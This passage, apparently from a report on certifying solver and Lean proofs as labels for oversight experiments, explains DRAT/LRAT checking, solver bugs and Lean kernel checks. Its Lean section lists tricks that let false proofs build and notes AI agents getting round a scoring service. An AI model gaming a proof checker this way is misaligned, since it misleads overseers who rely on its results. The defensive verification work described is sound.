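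Deletions keep the checker's list of active clauses short. The checker doesn't have to test them, because dropping a clause never removes a solution, although some checkers handle certain deletions differently from the definition. Every unsatisfiable formula has a DRAT proof, and the time needed to check a proof grows at most roughly as the cube of its size. DRAT is about as powerful as resolution with new variables, and nobody has yet found formulas that provably need exponentially long proofs in that system.

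RAT steps are rare in solver output. Cruz-Filipe, Heule and colleagues tested proof checkers in *Efficient Certified RAT Verification* on proofs from a solver they chose because it was the only one in the 2016 competition that used RAT regularly. Even in its proofs, fewer than 1% of the 381 million lines needed more than RUP. These lines take more computation to check because the checker has to go through every clause that contains the negated pivot.

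### From the solver to a verified checker

A DRAT proof is easy to write but takes a lot of computation to check. It lists the clauses but not the reasons they pass, so the checker has to search for the forced moves itself, and confirming a single clause can take thousands of them. Fast checkers need clever data structures and shortcuts. DRAT-trim, for instance, works backward from the empty clause and tests only the clauses needed to derive it. Each shortcut makes the program longer, harder to trust, and harder to prove correct formally.

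Cruz-Filipe and colleagues split the job in two. An ordinary fast program does the searching and writes down what it found as hints, in a format called LRAT. A second program, which is much simpler and formally verified, then follows the hints. For the four-clause example, the LRAT proof is:

```
5 1 0 1 2 0
6 0 5 3 4 0
```

The first line adds clause 5, (*a*), and gives the hint "use clause 1, then clause 2". The second adds clause 6, the empty clause, and points to clauses 5, 3 and 4. The checker looks up each clause in the hint and crosses out the literals already set to false. If exactly one literal is left, the checker sets it to true and goes to the next clause. If none is left, it has found the conflict and accepts the new clause. If two or more are left, the hint is wrong and the checker rejects the proof. For a RAT step, the hints must also cover every clause that contains the negated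 pivot, and the checker confirms that none is missing.

Entrants in the 2025 SAT Competition, the field's annual contest, could choose among three chains of this kind:

| Program in the middle, unverified | Final checker, verified | What the final checker reads |
|---|---|---|
| DPR-trim, an extension of DRAT-trim | cake_lpr | LRAT, or LPR, an extension of it |
| GRATgen | GRATchk | GRAT, another format with hints |
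| VeriPB | CakePB | Inequalities over true-or-false variables, in a restricted "kernel" format |

SAT Competition's *Output Format* lists a fourth chain for 2026, based on a rule called substitution redundancy. More permissive rules can make proofs much shorter. *Verified Propagation Redundancy and Compositional UNSAT Checking in CakeML* (Tan, Heule and Myreen, 2023) gives a 12-line proof that four pigeons do not fit into three holes, using propagation redundancy, the rule behind LPR. An automatic conversion of the same proof to RAT has 264 lines.

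Like VeriPB, the other two programs in the middle can stay outside the trusted base because of what the developers proved about the final checker. Cruz-Filipe and colleagues built a version of the LRAT checker in the proof assistant Coq and proved that, for every formula and every possible set of hints, if the checker accepts, the formula is unsatisfiable. The theorem assumes nothing about where the hints came from, so a buggy or dishonest source cannot get a false claim accepted. The middle program may even turn a faulty DRAT proof into a correct LRAT proof, and the label would then be right even though the solver's proof was wrong.

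This guarantee requires the final checker to read the original formula directly. If it took the clauses from the middle program's output, that program could alter them, and the checker might correctly confirm that a different formula is unsatisfiable. Unlike LRAT, the earlier GRIT format included copies of the formula's clauses in the proof, so someone had to check separately that the copies matched the original.

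Errors do occur in the middle step, DRAT-trim. In tests by Cruz-Filipe and colleagues, it produced hinted proofs for 225 formulas. A checker that had been verified in the proof assistant ACL2 accepted 212 of them and rejected 11 as invalid. Of the other two runs, one crashed and one ran out of memory. The researchers inspected the smallest rejected proofs by hand and confirmed that they were invalid. An experimenter using this chain would have lost 13 labels, but DRAT-trim's faults would not have caused any wrong ones to be recorded.

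### What remains to be trusted

Even if a checker's algorithm has been verified in a proof assistant, the program that runs can still have bugs. Tan and colleagues list three places where they can enter: the tool that translates the verified algorithm into an ordinary programming language, the extra code written to read files and handle commands, and the compiler that turns everything into machine code. A bug in any of these could make the program accept a false proof that the verified algorithm would reject.

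The home page of GRAT sets out the trusted base of GRATchk item by item. Besides the hardware, the operating system and the compiler, it includes:

- the logical core of the proof assistant Isabelle/HOL
- Isabelle's code generator
- a small parser that turns the formula file into a list of integers
- a short piece of code that reads the command line and prints the result
- the correctness theorem itself, which has to say what users think it says

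People can read the last item themselves, since the definition of a satisfiable formula takes only a few lines. The page's evidence for the first item is that fewer than five bugs were reported in the logical core over a decade, and none led to a false theorem being accepted unnoticed.

cake_lpr has a smaller trusted base. Tan and colleagues wrote it in CakeML, a programming language whose compiler is itself formally verified, so their theorem covers the machine code. It states that if the program prints "s VERIFIED UNSAT", the file it was given contains an unsatisfiable formula. They also proved that the parser is faithful in one important respect: writing any well-formed formula to a file and reading it back returns the same formula. What remains is the proof assistant HOL4, a model of how the program exchanges data with the operating system, and assumptions about how the processor behaves.

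The theorem guarantees soundness but not completeness, and cake_lpr may run out of memory on a valid proof. The experimenter should record either this failure or a rejected proof as "no label", never as "satisfiable".

### What checking costs

The SAT Competition's time limits are a rough guide to how much time to set aside for checking. *The Results of SAT Competition 2025* (Codel, Fazekas and colleagues, 2025) describes a limit of 5,000 seconds for solving a formula and 45,000 seconds for checking the proof. If checking timed out, the formula counted as unsolved. The checking limit is nine times as long to allow for the worst cases. The organizers say that checking usually takes about as long as solving, and that the LRAT stage is much faster. Memory was a more immediate problem. The 2025 machines had 30 gigabytes, compared with the 128 that entrants were used to, and some runs crashed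 while checking large proofs.

Verified checking no longer has to be slow. GRAT's developers compared tools on 235 proofs from solvers in the 2016 competition. Their chain, which ends in a verified checker, took 44 hours, while the unverified DRAT-trim took 72. They also report that satisfiable results are much faster to check. GRATchk confirmed the solutions of 241 satisfiable formulas in about 100 seconds, which is under half a second each, compared with about 11 minutes for each proof of unsatisfiability.

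Labels are now more likely to be lost during the search for hints than during the check that follows. Tan and colleagues took 102 unsatisfiable formulas from a 2019 competition and gave each tool 5,000 seconds. DRAT-trim failed to finish on five, and cake_lpr confirmed the other 97. The GRAT chain, which can search on several processor cores at once, completed 100. Losses of 2% to 5% are small, but they probably fall mostly on formulas with long proofs, which would make the remaining test set somewhat easier.

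Competition results can serve as labels, but not all of them come with certificates. According to SAT Competition's *Competition Tracks*, solvers in the 2026 main track had to certify both "satisfiable" and "unsatisfiable" answers. Solvers in the parallel track, which use many cores at once, had to certify only "satisfiable" answers, so an "unsatisfiable" answer from that track has to be taken on trust. An experimental track is for techniques that cannot yet produce proofs.

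SAtRes' *Our FLoC 2026* (2026), a report by a research group in Karlsruhe, gives some idea of how much proof checking reduces a parallel solver's performance. The group's solver won the track with 300 formulas solved. The group also entered a variant that checks its proof while it runs, which solved markedly fewer. But the variant was built on a different underlying solver, so checking may account for only part of the difference.

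### Proofs of hundreds of terabytes

Solvers have answered mathematical questions that no human had, sometimes with very large certificates. One is the Boolean Pythagorean triples problem, which asks whether the whole numbers can be divided into two groups so that neither contains three numbers with *a*² + *b*² = *c*². Heule, Kullmann and Marek showed that this is possible for the numbers up to 7,824 but not up to 7,825. Anyone can check the division for 7,824 in a second, but the proof that none exists for 7,825 takes up almost 200 terabytes.

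Schur number five is the largest *n* for which one can color the numbers from 1 to *n* with five colors so that no *a*, *b* and *c* of the same color satisfy *a* + *b* = *c*. Heule (2017) proved in *Schur Number Five* that it is 160. A solver can find such a coloring of the first 160 numbers in less than a minute. Ruling out a coloring of the first 161 took more than 14 years of processor time, run on many processors in parallel over less than three days.

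Both computations used a method called cube-and-conquer. One program splits the problem into a large number of cases, a million for the triples and about ten million for Schur number five. Solvers then refute the cases separately. The full proof has three parts:

1. a proof that any simplification of the original formula preserved satisfiability
2. a refutation of each case
3. a proof that the cases cover every possibility

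The first part of the Schur proof justifies treating the five colors as interchangeable, which saves the solver from exploring 120 versions of every coloring. This justification required almost a million added clauses but took up only 35 megabytes, which is negligible compared with the second part.

*Efficient Certified Resolution Proof Checking* (2016) describes a later run in which researchers regenerated the refutations for the triples problem and ran a verified checker on them. The table compares that run with Heule's.

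| | Boolean Pythagorean triples | Schur number five |
|---|---|---|
| Solving | About 4 CPU-years at first; 1.4 when repeated with the cases already known | Just over 14 CPU-years |
| Proof without hints | 175 TB | 880 TB, compressed |
| Adding hints | 2.4 CPU-years | 20.5 CPU-years |
| Proof with hints | 389 TB | 2,180 TB, compressed |
| Verified checking | 7.1 CPU-years | 15.6 CPU-years |

For the triples problem, verified checking took five times as long as the repeated solving run, but for Schur number five it took only slightly longer than solving. The main reason is probably that Heule's checker for Schur number five, built in ACL2, was better than the one used for the triples problem, built in Coq. When Cruz-Filipe and colleagues compared an extended version of the Coq checker with an ACL2 checker, the Coq checker processed about 3 megabytes of proof a minute and the ACL2 checker about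 207. In both projects, these checks did not cover the translation of the mathematical question into a formula, though the program that does this is only a dozen or so lines long.

Few people can store or download proofs of this size. Heule, Kullmann and Marek compressed theirs to 14 terabytes but decided that was still too large to share, so they published the 68-gigabyte list of cases instead. Anyone can use the list to regenerate the refutations in about 13,000 hours of processor time and check them in another 16,000. An experimenter with thousands of smaller formulas can likewise save space by storing each formula, the exact version of the solver and its settings instead of the proof, and producing the proof again if someone questions the label.

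Running many checkers in parallel shortens checking time. Tan and colleagues extended cake_lpr so that each copy can check a different part of one proof, and proved that the combined result is sound. They tested it on a solver's proof of a case of the Erdős discrepancy problem, a question about sequences of plus and minus ones. Running one copy at a time took 65 minutes, and running 128 threads in parallel took one minute. Each copy prints a fingerprint of the files it read to guard against mix-ups between machines, and a final run confirms that the fingerprints match and that no part of the proof is missing.

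The newest systems check proofs during the search. In SAtRes' *FMCAD'26* (2026), the Karlsruhe group announces the first formally verified checker that can do this for solvers that run on many machines and exchange learned clauses. Checking during the search removes the need to store hundreds of terabytes of proof data, but without a stored proof, an outsider who doubts the label has to rerun the whole computation.

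## Wrong answers from solvers and what proof checking catches

Solvers sometimes give wrong answers, and these are hard to notice without a proof. An experimenter might still trust a solver with a good record, because checking proofs of unsatisfiability takes about as much computing time as finding them and loses a few percent of the labels. For most formulas this would probably do no harm.

### Testing solvers with random problems

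Most known solver bugs were found by fuzzing, in which a program feeds a solver many random but valid inputs and looks for failures. Robert Brummayer and Armin Biere applied it to SMT solvers in 2009. In *Automated Testing and Debugging of SAT and QBF Solvers* (2010), Brummayer, Lonsing and Biere extended it to SAT solvers and to solvers for quantified Boolean formulas (QBF), which add "for all" and "there exists" to ordinary logic. They found faults that caused crashes, assignments that did not satisfy the formula, and wrong answers about whether a formula was satisfiable. To locate a fault, they used delta debugging, in which a second program deletes parts of the input as long as the failure still occurs.

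Fuzzing has the same problem as labeling, since nobody knows the right answer to a random formula. Testers can run several solvers and look for disagreements, or they can build formulas whose answer they know in advance. Mansur, Christakis and colleagues used the second method in *Detecting Critical Bugs in SMT Solvers Using Blackbox Mutational Fuzzing*. Their tool, STORM, turns an existing formula into new ones that are satisfiable by construction, so a solver that answers "unsatisfiable" is wrong. They tested seven mature SMT solvers and found 29 previously unknown bugs of this kind in three of them.

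A later five-year fuzzing campaign on the SMT solvers Z3 and cvc5 found 1,825 distinct bugs. Of these, 483 were soundness bugs, which make a solver give a wrong answer instead of crashing or giving up. Tests of 61 releases of the two solvers on 8 million formulas suggest that recent versions are more often correct. But fuzzing targets unusual inputs, and the campaign counted each bug once, however often it occurs, so these figures don't measure what share of labels would be wrong.

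Competition proofs give a better estimate of how often SAT solvers are wrong. Rebola-Pardo and Biere (2019, *Two Flavors of DRAT*) ran DRAT-trim on the proofs from every solver in the 2017 SAT Competition. The solvers reported "unsatisfiable" 2,085 times. DRAT-trim accepted 1,857 of the proofs, ran out of time on 220 and rejected 8. A formula can be unsatisfiable even if its proof is faulty, so at most 0.4% of the answers whose checks finished were wrong, and perhaps none were. But the developers knew their proofs would be checked, and solvers that have never had to produce proofs may do worse.

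### Wrong optima

Solvers have a worse record on optimization problems. In maximum satisfiability (MaxSAT), some clauses are hard and the others are soft, each with a weight. The solver looks for an assignment that makes every hard clause true and minimizes the cost, which is the total weight of the false soft clauses.

In *MaxSAT Fuzzing and Delta Debugging*, Paxian and Biere (2026) tested 43 solvers from the field's annual contests from 2022 to 2024. For each random problem, they ran a group of solvers, checked the solutions, and recorded the lowest cost any solver reached. Any solver that claimed a higher cost was optimal was wrong. They ran seven problem generators for 100 hours each on every group and found 219 distinct failures. These included crashes and extreme slowdowns, but nearly every solver in the main weighted tracks of 2022 and 2023 claimed at least one optimum that another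 solver beat.

In one case, five solvers gave the same wrong answer. Delta debugging reduced the problem to nine clauses and six variables, which allow only 64 assignments. The top four solvers from the main 2022 track, and a fifth based on Z3, all reported an optimal cost of 2. A sixth solver found an assignment with a cost of 1.

Three of the five had passed the problem to the integer programming solver SCIP before starting their own search. When the researchers switched SCIP off, all three gave the right answer. SCIP does not explain the other two errors, and the Z3-based solver reached its cost of 2 with a different assignment from the rest. A majority vote among the six would have produced a wrong label. Voting is less reliable when solvers share components, because their errors are not independent.

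The contest's organizers responded by requiring entrants to pass a suite of small problems on which earlier solvers had failed. The number of distinct failures per solver fell from 6.1 in 2022 and 6.6 in 2023 to 3.0 in 2024. Paxian and Biere attribute part of the drop to the suite, and at least two teams had also used the fuzzer during development. More solvers shared the testing time in 2024, which could have lowered the count, but each solver still ran on more problems than in 2023, so the improvement seems real. Three known failures per solver is still a lot for a source of labels.

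Constraint and integer programming solvers have similar faults. According to Bjørner and colleagues, it is well documented that even the best ones sometimes return solutions that violate the constraints or wrongly claim that a solution is optimal. They add that when a solver handles subproblems for a larger program, an off-by-one mistake can grow into a huge error in the overall result.

### Competitions with and without certificates

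Competitions run many solvers on the same problems, so they can expose errors that a single user would miss. Wetzler (2013), in *Mechanically-Verified Validation of Satisfiability Solvers*, notes that the winners of the 2011 and 2012 hardware model checking competitions gave contradictory results. Hardware model checkers decide whether a circuit design can reach a forbidden state, so at least one winner was wrong about a design. Wetzler's remedy was to check solvers' output. A single checker can serve many solvers, whereas a proof that a solver's code is correct covers only that solver, and its developers have to extend the proof whenever they add a technique.

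Most answers in the Pseudo-Boolean Competition (2025) had no certificate. The organizers disqualified 6 of 67 solver versions. Under the rules, a wrong answer disqualified a solver from the category in which it occurred, although entrants could submit up to three bug fixes. The organizers did not say in their results summary what each of the six got wrong.

Six is a minimum because, as CRIL warns, a wrong "no solution" answer without a certificate could be caught only if another solver had found a solution. This check is weakest on the hardest problems, because few solvers finish them, and those are the problems for which an experimenter most wants superhuman labels.

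The main track of the SAT Competition does not depend on rivals in this way. Codel and colleagues list two grounds for disqualification in 2025: an assignment that does not satisfy the formula, and an answer of "unsatisfiable" for a formula known to be satisfiable. But a solver also has to supply a proof of unsatisfiability, so a false "unsatisfiable" should earn no credit even when nobody knows the right answer. The organizers listed the status of 62 of the 400 formulas as unknown.

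Some of the pseudo-Boolean solvers also competed in certified tracks on the same problems, so the results show how many labels an experimenter would lose by requiring certificates.

| | Problems | Solved by the best solver overall | Solved by the best solver, counting only certified answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Is there a solution? | 502 | 406 | 386 |
| What is the best solution? | 555 | 358 | 328 |

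The loss is 5% in the first row and 8% in the second. Writing the proofs causes little of it. For the first question, the best certified solver solved 387 problems with proof logging on and 388 with it off. For the second, it solved slightly more with logging on. Most of the loss occurs because the strongest solvers did not log proofs. The proof-logging version of another solver, Exact, solved 285 of the optimization problems, but only 234 of those answers were certified.

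VeriPB and CakePB confirmed 3,370 proofs, 86% of them within 15 minutes. Another 53 checks were still unfinished after ten hours, and checking took up to 2,387 times as long as solving. An experimenter who sets a short time limit will lose few labels, but should record which problems were affected.

### When the proof is right and the label is wrong

Paxian and Biere also fuzzed three MaxSAT solvers that log proofs for VeriPB. One of them, CGSS, returned a wrong answer even though VeriPB had accepted the proof.

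The problem has three variables and five soft clauses. Two of the clauses need opposite values of the first variable, so one of them must be false. Setting the variable to true adds 10,423,761,748,800,001 to the cost, and setting it to false adds 10,423,761,748,799,999. CGSS read the weights as floating-point numbers, which cannot represent every integer of this size, and rounded both to 10,423,761,748,800,000. The two choices then had the same computed cost, and CGSS printed the worse one as optimal. Its proof contained a correct optimal solution, but version 1 of VeriPB did not compare the solution in the proof with the one the solver had printed.

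In version 2, the solver must restate its result at the end of the proof, and VeriPB checks that statement. VeriPB still has no access to what the solver prints elsewhere, so a separate program has to compare the two. An experimenter can avoid the problem by taking the label from the verified conclusion rather than from the solver's own output.

When the researchers repeated the test with newer versions of both programs, they saw crashes and rejected proofs, but no wrong answers with accepted proofs. Of the other two solvers, QMaxSATpb crashed often, and some of its proofs also crashed VeriPB. VeriPB accepted every proof from Pacose, whose developers had used the fuzzer throughout, as long as the weights stayed below 2⁶². Crashes like these reduce the number of labels an experimenter gets but don't make any of them wrong.

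The table compares how different faults affect a label when the experimenter trusts the solver's answer alone and when they require a proof that passes checking.

| Fault | Solver's word accepted | Proof required |
|---|---|---|
| A bug leads the solver to a wrong answer | Wrong label, unless another solver contradicts it | No label |
| A faulty compiler or processor corrupts the answer | Wrong label | No label |
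| The solver reaches the right answer through an invalid step | Correct label | Usually no label |
| The solver crashes or runs out of time | No label | No label |
| The solver prints a different answer from the one it proved | Wrong label | Wrong label, unless someone compares the two |
| The formula does not express the intended question | Label for a different question | Label for a different question |
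| A bug or hardware error affects the checker | Does not arise | Wrong label possible |

### Invalid steps behind correct answers

The third row of the table shows why certificates are useful for debugging, though it may look like a drawback. Suppose a bug sometimes makes a solver add an unjustified clause. If the formula is unsatisfiable anyway, the solver still reports "unsatisfiable", and a test that looks only at the answer passes. The bug causes a wrong answer only when the extra clause leaves a satisfiable formula with no solutions, which may be very rare. Bjørner and colleagues describe such bugs as nearly impossible to find by ordinary testing. A proof checker can find them even when the answer is right, because it examines the steps.

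Developers also don't need to know the right answer to use this method. They can generate any formula, run the solver and check the proof. They can therefore test a solver on the problems it will label, even if no human can solve those problems.

DRAT-trim checks only the proof steps that the final result depends on. This is good enough for a label, but an unjustified clause among the skipped steps goes unnoticed. A developer looking for solver bugs would do better to have every added clause checked.

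### Deletions that DRAT checkers ignore

DRAT checkers have a fault too. The proofs they accept differ slightly from those the definition of DRAT allows, because of how they handle deletions. A checker keeps a list of the values that unit propagation has forced so far, so that it doesn't have to work them out again for every clause. If the proof deletes a clause that forced one of those values, that value and others that depended on it may no longer be forced, or another clause may still force them. Working out which values are still forced disrupts the data structures that make checkers fast.

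Standard checkers therefore skip the deletion of any clause that is unit under the current list, meaning one of its literals is true and all the others are false. Keeping the clause in the formula can change the verdict on later steps in either direction.

A correct proof can fail. Suppose the proof has already derived (*a*), and *w* is a new variable. The proof does the following:

1. It adds (*w* or not *a*). This passes the RAT test with pivot *w*, because no clause contains not *w*.
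2. It deletes that clause.
3. It adds (not *w* or not *a*). By the definition, this passes with pivot not *w*, because no remaining clause contains *w*.

While the first clause was present, it forced *w* to be true because *a* is true. A standard checker therefore ignores step 2. At step 3 it still has a clause containing *w*, so the test normally fails and the checker rejects the proof.

A checker can also accept an incorrect proof. If a proof deletes a clause that a later step needs, that step is invalid under the definition, but the checker still has the clause and accepts the step. Rebola-Pardo and Biere give complete examples of both kinds, which they confirmed on DRAT-trim and GRATgen.

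A checker that ignores some deletions can accept an incorrect proof, but this cannot produce a wrong label. Rebola-Pardo and Biere argue that ignoring deletions amounts to removing those lines from the proof and checking the rest. If the rest passes, it is a correct DRAT proof for the original formula. Such a proof exists only for an unsatisfiable formula, so the formula is unsatisfiable even if the original proof was incorrect. The same holds for any other change the checker makes to the proof, provided that it leaves the formula alone and the changed proof passes.

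Of the 2017 competition proofs, DRAT-trim accepted 1,857 and ignored at least one deletion in 1,774 of them (95.5%). It ignored more than a thousand deletions in 814 proofs, and 373,710 in a single proof. Ignoring many of these deletions may not have changed the verdict, but nobody could tell because no checker at the time followed the definition.

Rebola-Pardo and Cruz-Filipe, in *Complete and Efficient DRAT Proof Checking*, then built a checker that could either ignore deletions or follow the definition. They took 11 formulas that solvers in the 2017 competition had handled quickly and collected 44 proofs from four of the solvers. When the checker ignored deletions, it agreed with DRAT-trim on every proof. When it followed the definition, it rejected more than half of the proofs that DRAT-trim accepted. The paper's figures imply 26 rejections in one place and 24 in another. None of the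 disputed proofs contained a RAT step, so the conflict over *w* described above was not the cause. All the proofs from one solver, CaDiCaL, passed under both rules, which suggested that the problem was in how the other three solvers wrote their proofs.

Altmanninger and Rebola-Pardo (2020), in *Frying the Egg, Roasting the Chicken*, traced it to code based on MiniSat, an older solver from which 30 of the 36 entrants in the 2018 competition descended. Once such a solver has permanently fixed a variable's value, it can discard the clause that forced the value and keep the value itself. It records the discarded clause as a deletion in the proof. Under the definition, a checker should then drop the value too, and later steps that rely on it fail. Standard checkers ignore the mistaken deletion and keep the value, as the solver did, so those steps still pass.

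The paper includes a small patch that stops MiniSat-based solvers from writing these deletions, so ordinary proofs should then satisfy both versions of the rules. It also presents a checker that follows the definition and runs about as fast as DRAT-trim, so speed is no longer a strong reason to ignore deletions. With this checker, the researchers confirmed that a large share of the proofs from the latest competition violated the definition.

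The mismatch does cause trouble for developers, because a rejected proof may mean that the solver has a bug, that the checker has one, or that the two follow different rules about deletions. Verified checkers don't help, because their theorems cover only proofs they accept. Altmanninger and Rebola-Pardo therefore designed a certificate for rejections, which a small separate program can use to confirm that a step in the proof is invalid. An experimenter who only wants labels doesn't need this certificate and can leave the formula unlabeled. But if one solver's proofs are rejected far more often than another's, these certificates can help show whether the solver is unsound or its proofs merely handle deletions carelessly.

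## How Lean checks a proof

Lean's language can express most of ordinary mathematics, whereas SAT proofs cover only questions expressible as formulas over true-or-false variables. Lean's shared library, Mathlib, contains nearly 300,000 theorems and over 100,000 definitions (Hales 2026, *What mathematicians should know about the Lean Theorem Prover*). Much as with SAT proofs, large unverified programs produce the proof, and a smaller program, the kernel, checks it.

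### Proofs as terms

In Lean, every expression, or term, has a type. The term 3 has the type "natural number", and a function that doubles numbers has the type "natural number → natural number". Propositions are types too, and a proof of a proposition is a term of that type. To check a proof, the kernel works out the term's type and compares that type with the theorem's statement.

The ordinary parts of logic correspond to types. A proof of "*P* and *Q*" is a pair containing a proof of *P* and a proof of *Q*. A proof of "*P* implies *Q*" is a function that turns any proof of *P* into a proof of *Q*. A proof that some number has a property is also a pair, containing the number and a proof that it has the property. In an example from *Lecture 4 — Introduction to Lean*, the proof that some number has the square 4 consists of the number 2 and a proof that 2² = 4.

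### One theorem from source text to kernel

The following theorem, adapted from the same lecture, states that "*P* and *Q*" implies "*Q* and *P*":

```
theorem swap (P Q : Prop) (h : P ∧ Q) : Q ∧ P := by
  constructor
  · exact h.2
  · exact h.1
```

The first line is the statement to prove. Given two propositions, *P* and *Q*, and a proof *h* of "*P* and *Q*", there is a proof of "*Q* and *P*". The lines after `by` are tactics, small programs that build the proof. `constructor` splits the goal into two, first *Q* and then *P*. The next line proves *Q* using the second half of *h*, and the last line proves *P* using the first half.

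A program called the elaborator reads this text, runs the tactics and fills in whatever the author left implicit. It produces a complete term:

```
fun P Q h => And.intro h.2 h.1
```

`And.intro` is the function that combines a proof of *A* and a proof of *B* into a proof of "*A* and *B*".

The kernel receives this term and the statement, but not the tactics. Since *h* has the type "*P* and *Q*", its second half has the type *Q* and its first half has the type *P*. So `And.intro` returns a term of type "*Q* and *P*", which matches the statement, and the kernel accepts it. If a buggy tactic had put the halves in the wrong order, the term would have had the type "*P* and *Q*", and the kernel would have rejected it.

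Longer proofs refer to earlier theorems by name, so the kernel doesn't have to recheck their proofs. Other proofs are short because they leave a calculation to the kernel. Given `2 + 2 = 4` and the tactic `decide`, the elaborator produces a tiny term, and the kernel calculates whether 2 + 2 equals 4 while checking it. A proof's size is therefore a poor guide to how long it takes to check.

In *Postmortem for Kernel Soundness Bug #14576*, Lean's creator, de Moura (2026), describes the elaborator as "untrusted by design". The same is true of the tactics and the code that displays terms to the user. Together they contain tens of thousands of lines, but a bug in them cannot make Lean accept a false theorem, because the kernel checks the finished term.

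But the elaborator also translates the statement, so if it gives a symbol an unexpected meaning, the kernel may correctly accept a proof of the wrong theorem. The display can mislead too. *A “proof” of Fermat’s Last Theorem that fits the margin* (Ilunga, 2026) shows that Lean 4.33.1 put its blue check marks beside a nonsensical proof because of a fault in a low-level text function outside the kernel.

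The kernel's rules come with three standard axioms. One makes two propositions equal if each implies the other. Another lets a proof pick an element from any non-empty collection. The third concerns quotients, which treat related objects as equal. Earlier work showed that Lean's logic is free of contradiction exactly if a slightly extended form of ordinary set theory is. The extension adds infinitely many "strongly inaccessible cardinals", which are infinities so large that the usual axioms cannot prove they exist. Building on that work, Bresolin and Mamino (2026) prove in *Reflections on Trusting Lean* that the same statements about whole numbers and sets of whole numbers are provable in both systems. A mathematician who accepts that set theory therefore has little reason to doubt Lean's logic, though the program that implements it could still have bugs.

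### What a successful build can hide

In everyday use, a successful build means that the kernel accepted a proof based on the definitions, theorems and axioms in the file and its imports, even if some of those are worthless. The Lean Language Reference's *Validating a Lean Proof* describes a series of stricter checks, and the table shows which problems each one catches.

| What the build can hide | How to detect it |
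|---|---|
| `sorry`, a placeholder for a missing proof, in an earlier result | `#print axioms` lists `sorryAx` |
| An axiom that the author added | `#print axioms` lists it by name |
| A step that rests on running compiled code | `#print axioms` lists `Lean.trustCompiler` (up to Lean 4.28.0) |
| A theorem that skipped the kernel | Replaying the stored proofs through the kernel |
| Code that changes what the statement means | Comparing the statement with a trusted copy |
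| Code that tampers with the computer during the build | No later check on that computer is reliable, so the build needs a sandbox |

Authors use `sorry` to leave a gap in a proof while they work on something else. Lean warns about a `sorry` in the theorem itself, but the theorem still gets its check marks if an earlier result it uses contains one. Lean treats a gap as an axiom, so authors can find these gaps with the command `#print axioms`, which lists every axiom the theorem depends on, directly or through other results. An ordinary theorem should depend on no axioms beyond the three standard ones.

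For long calculations, authors can use compiled evaluation, which they invoke with `native_decide`. Lean compiles the calculation to machine code, runs it, and has the kernel accept the result. This is much faster than calculating inside the kernel, but it adds to the trusted base both the compiler and every place where a library replaces a definition with a faster version for compiled code. If an author defines a function that returns "false" and attaches a compiled version that returns "true", one proof can use the definition and another the compiled version. Together, the two proofs give a contradiction, from which anything can be proved.

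Lean's own tactics use the shortcut in a fixed way that Lean's developers have vetted, and the manual describes those uses as generally trustworthy. But separate checkers cannot check proofs that use the shortcut, because they have no access to Lean's compiler. PBLean relies on compiled code in this way, so only Lean can check the proofs behind its labels.

The remaining problems arise because tactics are programs, and an author can write new ones. While Lean elaborates a file, a tactic can delete files, change notation, or add a theorem to Lean's records without sending it to the kernel. A tool called lean4checker (leanchecker in recent versions) catches the last of these by running each stored proof through the kernel again.

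Sonny's *What "Lean-Verified" Means, and What It Does Not* presents seven files that all build successfully. One contains no trick, five appear to prove that 2 + 2 = 5, and one treats 1 as a prime number. `#print axioms` exposed two of the six tricks, and a kernel replay exposed a third. The other three passed every automated check, including a check by a separately written kernel. Their proofs were valid but their definitions were misleading, so only someone who read the definitions could catch them.

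`#print axioms` has weaknesses. Rute (2025) argued in a discussion among Lean users that a tool for judging hostile proofs should not rely on it, because it belongs to the user interface and may have bugs. Its output for the same proof can also change between Lean versions. Artificial Wasteland's *The Footprint Moved* gives a one-line proof that depends on two of the standard axioms under Lean 4.35.0 and on all three under 4.36.0, because the newer version fills in one step from a different part of the library. The change is harmless, but an experimenter should record the Lean version with each label.

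### Proofs from an untrusted author

The current edition of The Lean Language Reference puts unreviewed AI-generated proofs in the same category as deliberate attacks. The precautions are worth taking in an oversight experiment, because they are little trouble compared with a corrupted test. Breitner (2026), in *Riemann con leche*, reports never having seen an AI agent try to exploit a bug in Lean unless someone had asked it to. But the proofs in an oversight experiment may come from a model in training, which is rewarded whenever a proof passes, and Wen and colleagues' agents did find ways around their scoring service.

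For such cases the manual recommends Comparator, a tool that Lean's developers first built for a series of AI mathematics competitions. Reservoir's *Comparator* sets out the procedure:

1. The experimenter writes the statement in a trusted file, the challenge, with `sorry` in place of a proof. The file imports only trusted libraries. This has to happen before anyone compiles the submission on that machine, since the submission's code could alter the challenge.
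2. Comparator builds the submission in a sandbox, where its code can write to little beyond the project's build folder.
3. A second program exports the theorems and proof terms as text. Lean's own compiled files are unsafe to load, because Lean copies them into memory without checking their format, and a specially made file could corrupt the checker. The exported text contains nothing that can run.
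4. Comparator confirms that the submission proves the same statement as the challenge and that every definition the statement uses is the same in both. It also confirms that the proof uses only permitted axioms.
5. It replays the exported proofs through Lean's kernel and, if the user chooses, through nanoda, an independent kernel written in the programming language Rust.

If every step succeeds, the challenge theorem has a proof, assuming the sandbox held, Comparator works, the logic is consistent and at least one of the kernels used is correct. The challenge also has to express the intended question, which no kernel can check.

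The sandbox restricts writing but not reading. A submission's code could search the disk for a stored proof of the same theorem and use it, so an experimenter should keep any such proofs on another machine.

Comparator allows a challenge to leave a definition blank for the submission to fill in. If a challenge uses this to ask whether a conjecture is true or false, the submission must define an answer and prove that the conjecture is equivalent to it. The submission can define the answer as the conjecture itself, which makes the proof trivial, so according to Reservoir's page, someone or something must inspect these answers separately. A simpler solution is to write two challenges, one with the statement and one with its negation, and record a label when a submission passes either.

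Lean 4.35.0 introduced a simpler command, `lake check`, for people checking their own projects. According to *Lean Now Ships with Verified Kernels* (de Moura, 2026), it works inside a sandbox, where it exports the project and rechecks it with a stripped-down copy of the official kernel. With `--paranoid`, it also runs four other kernels (nanoda, lean4lean, con-leche and con-ron) and another copy of the official kernel that stops if it detects corrupted memory, where the ordinary one might return a wrong answer. A false proof has to get past every kernel, so the extra ones help only if their bugs differ.

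One benchmark in Reservoir fixes the exact versions of the sandbox, the exporter and Comparator, so that everyone gets the same verdict on the same submission. But a fixed version keeps its bugs. In July 2026, a false disproof of the Collatz conjecture, a problem about sequences of whole numbers, passed both the official kernel and a week-old copy of nanoda. A newer version of nanoda would have rejected it. It seems best to fix the versions during an experiment, keep the exported proofs, and recheck them with the latest kernels before publishing.

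### The procedure on a very large proof

In November 2026, Levent Alpöge published an AI-written Lean proof of the Riemann hypothesis, a statement about the zeros of a function closely tied to the distribution of prime numbers. *Verification files for the Lean proof of the Riemann Hypothesis* (Sutherland, 2026) reports the checks as they stood late on 20 November. The proof covers five theorems in 175,187 modules, and its export is 62 gigabytes.

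| Check | Result |
|---|---|
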